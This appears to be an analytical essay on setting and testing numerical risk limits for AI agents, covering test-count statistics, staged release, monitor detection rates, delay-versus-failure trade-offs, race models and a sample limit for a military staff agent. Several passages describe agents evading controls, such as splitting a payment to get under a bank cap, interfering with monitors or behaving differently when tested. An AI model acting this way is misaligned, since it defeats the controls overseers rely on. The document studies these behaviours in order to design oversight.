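Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) shows why a clean test record alone justifies only limited confidence in a program. Suppose an engineer starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After *n* clean trials, the chance that the next *n* will also be clean is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), which is about one half when *n* is large. A program that has run perfectly for a year would therefore have only about an even chance of running perfectly for another. To be much more confident, the engineer needs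 good reasons beyond the test record.

AI developers can run tests much faster than airlines can accumulate flights. A company running 10 million simulated tasks a day would finish 3 billion in 300 days, and at 10 cents each they would cost $300 million. A few companies could afford that, but they would have to keep the model unchanged for most of a year and generate 3 billion tasks that were both independent of each other and typical of real use.

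To measure accurately how often an AI system misbehaves, tests would also have to recognize every failure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems in open-ended settings can fail in ways that hide the errors in their output. A test that records such failures as successes will underestimate the failure rate, however many trials it includes.

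### Evidence from release, monitoring and design

The usual reply is that engineers have never relied on testing alone. Nuclear engineers, for example, estimate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of parts. That method is hard to apply to AI without a full list of possible failures. However, Jackson and colleagues review an adaptation that gives risks in broad bands instead of exact probabilities, with the assumptions written down.

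Staged release is another source of evidence. Suppose a city wants its payment agent to attempt no more than one unauthorized payment per 100,000 bills. The city could begin with 30,000 simulated bills, and if the agent attempted no unauthorized payments, the result would support a limit of one in 10,000. The agent could then prepare real payments for a clerk to approve, so the clerk could stop a bad payment before any money left. If the city pays 50,000 bills a month, six months without an unauthorized attempt would provide the 300,000 clean trials it needs. These trials would be better evidence than the simulation because they come from the work the agent will do after release.

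Monitoring extends the evidence beyond the trial, but its value depends on what share of violations the monitor catches. Suppose a monitor detects 80% of violations and reports none in 3 million tasks. The upper bound on the true rate is 3 divided by 80% of 3 million, or 1.25 per million. If the monitor detects only 10% of violations, the bound rises to 10 per million. The city can estimate that share by planting known violations and counting how many the monitor reports. Anthropic's first search of its own transcripts missed one of the four break-ins, which shows why this check is worth doing.

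Design limits can reduce how much testing is needed. If the city's bank rejects any payment by the agent above $5,000, the agent can make a $1 million mistake only if the bank's control also fails. Suppose the agent attempts no oversized payments in 3,000 trials, and the bank blocks all of 30,000 planted attempts. The city can then be 95% confident that the agent attempts an oversized payment on at most one bill in 1,000, and 95% confident that the bank misses at most one attempt in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, an oversized payment gets through at most once in 10 million bills. The city would need 33,000 trials to support this limit, instead of the 30 million needed to test it directly, but its confidence in the combined figure would be about 90%, because either 95% bound could be wrong.

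The independence assumption is weaker for an AI agent than for a mechanical fault such as a broken pump, because an agent may look for a way around the control. For example, an agent trying to pay a $20,000 bill might split it into four payments of $5,000. The city should therefore test whether the agent tries to get around the control, as well as whether the control blocks a direct attempt. Siren is useful here because it measures what agents do when a barrier has a weakness.

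Staged release works best for harms that people can stop or reverse. A city can recover from a mistaken payment and learn from it. A developer who fears that an agent could help cause thousands of deaths can't wait for the first case to estimate the rate. The developer can count earlier steps, such as attempts to gain forbidden access or switch off a monitor, and set limits on those. How well those counts indicate the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the developer has correctly identified the steps that would lead to it.

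## How to weigh delay against failure and write a usable limit

Hegseth's claim that delay is riskier than imperfect alignment can be true of some AI systems but not others, depending on how much a delay would lower the chance of failure, how much harm a failure would do, and how much harm the delay itself would do. Rough estimates of these are often enough to decide whether to wait.

### The break-even rule

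Suppose a military command could field an AI agent today to schedule supply convoys, or test it for another month first. The command thinks there is a 2% chance that the agent has a fault that would cause a serious failure. A month of testing would find such a fault three times out of four, so the chance of failure would fall to 0.5%. A failure would do 1,000 units of harm and the delay would do 10, where a unit could be a million dollars or any other common measure.

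Waiting is worthwhile when:

fall in the chance of failure × loss from a failure > cost of the delay

Here waiting lowers the chance of failure by 1.5 percentage points. If a failure would lose 1,000 units, waiting saves 15 on average, which is more than the 10 lost to delay, so the command should wait. If a failure would lose only 500 units, waiting saves 7.5, and the command should field the agent today. The two choices are equally good when a failure would lose about 667 units.

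The command can also use the rule to decide how long to wait. If a second month of testing would cut the chance of failure from 0.5% to 0.2%, the command would gain 3 units and lose another 10 to the delay, so it should stop testing after one month.

A speed-first clause that covers every system gives the same answer whatever the figures are. These invented cases show the problem:

| System | Fall in chance of failure after a month of testing | Loss from a failure | Gain from waiting | Cost of delay | Better choice |
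|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summarizer | 10 points | 5 | 0.5 | 2 | Field now |
| Convoy scheduler | 1.5 points | 1,000 | 15 | 10 | Wait |
| Convoy scheduler during an offensive | 1.5 points | 1,000 | 15 | 40 | Field now |

In this example, a leader who always chose speed would be wrong once, losing 5 units on average, while one who always waited would be wrong twice, losing 26.5. Always waiting is therefore the worse policy here, but a leader who judged each case separately would avoid both losses.

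Hegseth also compares the total risk of moving too slowly with the total risk of imperfect alignment, but a decision about testing depends on how much the test would change each risk. Suppose losing the AI race would do a million units of harm, a thousand times as much as a convoy failure. If testing the scheduler for a month raised the chance of losing the race by one in 100,000, the delay would add 10 units of expected harm, and the command should still wait.

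### Permanent losses, early lessons and other people's harm

The size of the loss depends on whether people can undo it. If the command could cancel bad convoy orders within the hour, a failure might mean a loss of 100 units instead of 1,000, and waiting would gain only 1.5. If the trucks had already driven into an ambush, nobody could reverse the loss. A command that waits can still field the agent next month. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites the standard economic result that the value of waiting rises with the harm an irreversible mistake would do. But delay can cause permanent losses too, for example if soldiers die because a better warning system arrived late.

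Users discover faults that testers miss, a benefit of early fielding that the simple rule omits. The command can get much of that benefit at low risk. If one unit in 50 uses the scheduler first and harm is proportional to use, a failure would cause 20 units of harm, and the expected loss would be 0.4. The other 49 units could then learn from the trial.

Economists have reached similar conclusions about AI in general. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should adopt a technology gradually when it can learn about the risks over time, usually starting slowly and then speeding up. They also find that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

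*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a two-step rule. A regulator first chooses between immediate release and a limited trial. After a trial, it uses the results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. Hegseth's strategy encourages early fielding but doesn't specify which results should lead to withdrawal.

Whoever decides may also bear only part of the loss. If two-thirds of the 1,000 units would fall on civilians and allies, and the command counted only its own third, waiting would seem to gain 5 units and lose 10. The command would field the scheduler, even though waiting would be better for everyone combined.

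### When rivals are racing

Competition makes this problem worse. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how much a month of delay must improve safety before an AI company will accept it. In the model, three companies race from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A faster company collects its profits sooner and is more likely to win a commercial prize, but it leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any of the companies wipes out the value of all three.

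Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the running total of monthly risk, which nearly equals the probability of catastrophe when both are small. If one rule slowed all three companies together, none would lose ground to the others, so the only cost of a month's delay would be later profits, which Gan sets at 0.25% of their value. The companies should accept another month's delay if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points.

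A company that slows down alone also loses about 2.5% of its expected value because it becomes less likely to win the prize, which brings its total loss to 2.75%. Its delay also reduces the danger less, since two-thirds of the danger comes from its competitors. Suppose a month's delay would lower the hazard by 8.3 points if all three companies took it. If only one did, the hazard would fall by about 2.75 points, just enough to offset that company's loss. For a racing company to accept a month's delay alone, the delay must therefore be 33 times as effective at reducing the hazard as it would need to be under a common rule.

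In Gan's main example, the racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they take 69 months, and the chance falls to 6%. If the rule may delay them by at most a year, the chance falls only to 47%.

These figures are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes AI scenarios. Gan then chose how much speed matters in winning the prize to make the companies race at the assumed pace, so the 8.3 points aren't evidence that real companies race that hard. The model also assumes that each company spends a fixed 5% of its computing power on safety and never changes its pace, and it leaves out harm to everyone outside the companies.

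Gan's most important assumption is that the extra time produces useful safety research. If the research achieved nothing, delay would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous models already in use, and even a common rule would not slow the companies down. Similarly, a command that holds back its convoy scheduler for a month without testing it loses the 10 units and gains nothing.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. Even if every company had to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%, partly because the companies would race faster in response.

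Other models differ on whether fear of catastrophe alone can slow a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the catastrophe harms every competitor equally, so it cancels out of each one's decision, and nobody has a reason to wait even if the danger is enormous. That result depends on each competitor facing the same danger whatever it does. In Gan's model, a company that slows down makes itself somewhat safer.

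Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that self-interest alone can sometimes lead a firm to pause. In their model of two firms, danger begins when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, which advances at a fixed rate. Both firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels, either pattern can persist, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

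The reward for winning also matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each choose between racing and a moratorium. Under the paper's formula, if the countries are evenly matched and only one races, racing can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 73% when technological uncertainty is low, but only to about 52% when uncertainty is ten times as high. In either case, a country gains little by racing if losing safely is almost as good as winning.

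A country can run a short test without losing its lead. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers a rival that is six months behind and makes most of its early progress by absorbing the leader's ideas. If the leader stopped completely, the rival would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less to copy as the gap closed. Testing one military agent for 30 days is a much smaller pause. However, Gan's example is about who has the best models, and an armed force could still fall behind by fielding good models late.

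### Turning a tolerance into a test

Program managers can't repeat the break-even calculation for every software update, and a manager under pressure could choose figures that favor release. Setting a limit in advance avoids both problems.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that AI companies first set a direct limit on risk, then use it to help set capability thresholds. Suppose a company will accept at most one additional successful attack on a power grid per 100 years. Its analysts trace how a model could contribute to such an attack and estimate how capable it would have to be to exceed that limit. If they conclude that a model able to complete half of a set of hacking tasks would cause one additional attack every 50 years, the company needs stronger safeguards before its models reach that level.

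For now, Koessler and colleagues would base most release decisions on capability thresholds and use risk limits only to inform those decisions.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) includes safeguards in the calculation by pairing a key risk indicator, such as a test score, with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. In its hypothetical example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a hacking test, needs level 3 security on a published scale to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. A company that accepted less risk would need better security or a less capable model. If it couldn't reach the required level of control, it would have to pause development.

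Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, and that companies should publish their own until then. One of their sample tolerances allows a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That compounds to a 65% chance over ten years, which many governments would probably reject, but they can only object if the tolerance is written down.

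Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a written tolerance also makes it easier to notice when a company weakens its standards.

The hardest step is estimating how much real harm a given test score implies. Jackson and colleagues compare two proposed methods. In scenario-based estimation, analysts divide an attack into steps, experts estimate how much AI would help at each one, and a computer combines these estimates into a range for the total harm. A Bayesian network maps how factors such as the attacker's skill and the target's defenses affect one another, and calculates the chance that the harm will exceed a set limit.

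Most current risk models treat their factors as independent, although even ten factors form 45 pairs that might be linked. Bayesian networks can represent those links, but larger networks need many more estimates, and standard ones can't represent feedback, such as defenders adapting to attacks. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which method suits which risk. A limit on an agent's own misbehavior avoids much of this difficulty, because testers can count forbidden actions directly.

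A risk limit can also conflict with a deadline. The AI Futures Project has suggested capping the existential risk each company poses at, for example, 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. Even that cap is loose, since three companies that stayed at the cap for 18 months would together have about a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines a regulator that promises both a similar cap and a delay of no more than 12 months. In the example, without further safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. A company that devoted all its computing power to safety could halve the danger every 2.9 months, so it would need about 17 of the 30 months available to meet the cap. If safety research proved less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator couldn't keep both promises.

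The Pentagon faces a smaller version of this conflict, because 30 days of testing can support a limit only up to a certain strictness. Leaders who want a stricter limit must fund faster testing or accept a later date.

### Objections to numerical limits

People can choose a numerical limit before they can measure the risk well, as nuclear regulators did. They can then account for uncertainty by comparing the top of the estimated range with the limit. This addresses the most common objection, which is that numbers create false precision.

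Rough estimates are also often good enough. Suppose testing would lower the convoy scheduler's chance of failure by 0.5 to 3 percentage points. If a failure would lose 1,000 units, waiting would gain 5 to 30, so the command couldn't be sure the gain would exceed the 10 units lost to delay. If a failure would lose 10,000 units, waiting would gain 50 to 300, and the command should wait whichever estimate is right.

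Ziosi and colleagues are also concerned that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when safety is at stake, uncertainty is high and some harms are hard to price. This is a reason to set a maximum acceptable risk for the worst outcomes first, and to weigh costs against benefits only below that maximum.

Limits can also encourage gaming. To discourage artificially low risk estimates, Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and asking different people to estimate different steps of a scenario, which makes it harder for one person to skew the total estimate. People can game definitions too, for example by relabeling a serious incident as minor. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says a threshold should be specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict.

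Armed forces have good reasons for secrecy, but a limit can constrain people without being fully public. Jackson and colleagues favor tiered disclosure, in which some audiences see more than others. The Pentagon could publish who is responsible for each limit and how often systems exceed it, show the figures to congressional committees, and keep the test scenarios classified.

Finally, people disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people varied by a factor of 100,000 across industries and countries. Choosing a figure for AI will be contentious, but officials who refuse to choose one still accept some level of risk every time they field a system. If a failure would do 1,000 units of harm and a month's delay would do 10, fielding the scheduler today makes sense only if testing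 would lower the chance of failure by less than one percentage point. A written limit would let others question that assumption.

### A limit for a military staff agent

Suppose a headquarters uses an AI agent for a million tasks a year, such as drafting orders, booking transport and updating records. A separate monitor checks each action before it takes effect. The limit could read:

> At a million tasks a year, the agent may take an average of at most one serious unauthorized action every ten years. The program executive officer owns this limit. Operators must halt the agent if a serious unauthorized action takes effect, or if the monitor blocks four attempts at one within 30 days. The program executive officer may restart it only after the director of operational test and evaluation confirms the repair. In wartime, the theater commander may sign an order that raises the limit to one action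 a year and the threshold for halting to 16 blocked attempts. The order expires after 30 days.

An unauthorized action would count as serious if it deleted or altered official records, sent restricted information outside the network, entered a system unrelated to the task, or interfered with the monitor. To check this definition, the headquarters could have two teams classify the actions in the same 200 activity logs and rewrite the definition if the teams often disagreed.

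The headquarters chooses the limit of one serious unauthorized action in ten years. If such an action would cost $100 million on average, the headquarters is accepting an expected loss of $10 million a year, or $10 per task at a million tasks a year, so the agent's work should be worth more than $10 per task.

At a million tasks a year, the limit allows one serious unauthorized action per 10 million tasks. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting that rate directly with 95% confidence would take about 30 million trials without such an action. If the monitor stops 99% of attempts, the agent can attempt one per 100,000 tasks and still meet the limit. Supporting that rate with the same confidence would take about 300,000 trials without an attempt. At 10,000 trials a day, testers would finish in 30 days, within the time Hegseth's strategy allows for new models. At $1 per trial, the test would cost $300,000.

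A good agent could still fail this test. An agent that attempted a serious unauthorized action only once in a million tasks would be ten times better than required, but it would have a 26% chance of at least one attempt in 300,000 trials. After one attempt, testers would need about 474,000 trials in total to support the required rate. They could finish within 30 days by running about 16,000 a day, but they should decide on this extension before they begin.

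The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The trials resemble the agent's real work and are independent of one another.
- The agent behaves the same way in tests as it does at work.
- Testers recognize every serious unauthorized action.
- The monitor really stops 99% of attempts. Testers could support this figure by planting 300 attempts and confirming that it stops them all.
- The monitor doesn't share the agent's flaws, so it catches real attempts as reliably as planted ones.
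- Nobody changes the model, its instructions or its tools after the trials.
- The workload stays at a million tasks a year. At 10 million, the same rate would mean one serious unauthorized action every year.

If the headquarters doubts any of these, it can still use the agent for drafts that a person approves while it collects better evidence.

The program executive officer is responsible for the limit because someone must be accountable for it, but that officer also has reasons to deliver quickly. The director of operational test and evaluation should therefore count the violations, though this would require more staff than the director's office had after the 2025 cuts. Campos and colleagues similarly recommend separating the managers who decide on risk from the auditors who check them.

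The stop rule counts blocked attempts because serious unauthorized actions should be too rare to give an early warning. Even an agent that made ten times as many attempts as allowed would get one past the monitor only about once a year, but it would trigger the four-attempt rule in about 96% of 30-day periods. An agent exactly at its limit would trigger the rule in only about 1%. A single action that got past the monitor wouldn't prove that the agent had exceeded its limit, since an agent exactly at the limit has a 63% chance of at least one in ten years. The headquarters would still need to find the cause before using the agent again.

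The wartime exception is there because delay can do much more harm during a battle, as it does for the convoy scheduler during an offensive. With the limit ten times looser, testers need only 30,000 clean trials, so troops could have an updated model in three days instead of 30. But the commander accepts up to an 8% chance of a serious unauthorized action during the 30 days, instead of 0.8%. The monitor keeps running throughout. Unlike the waiver in Directive 3000.09, the exception ends automatically. A commander who needs more time must review the number of blocked attempts and then sign a new order.
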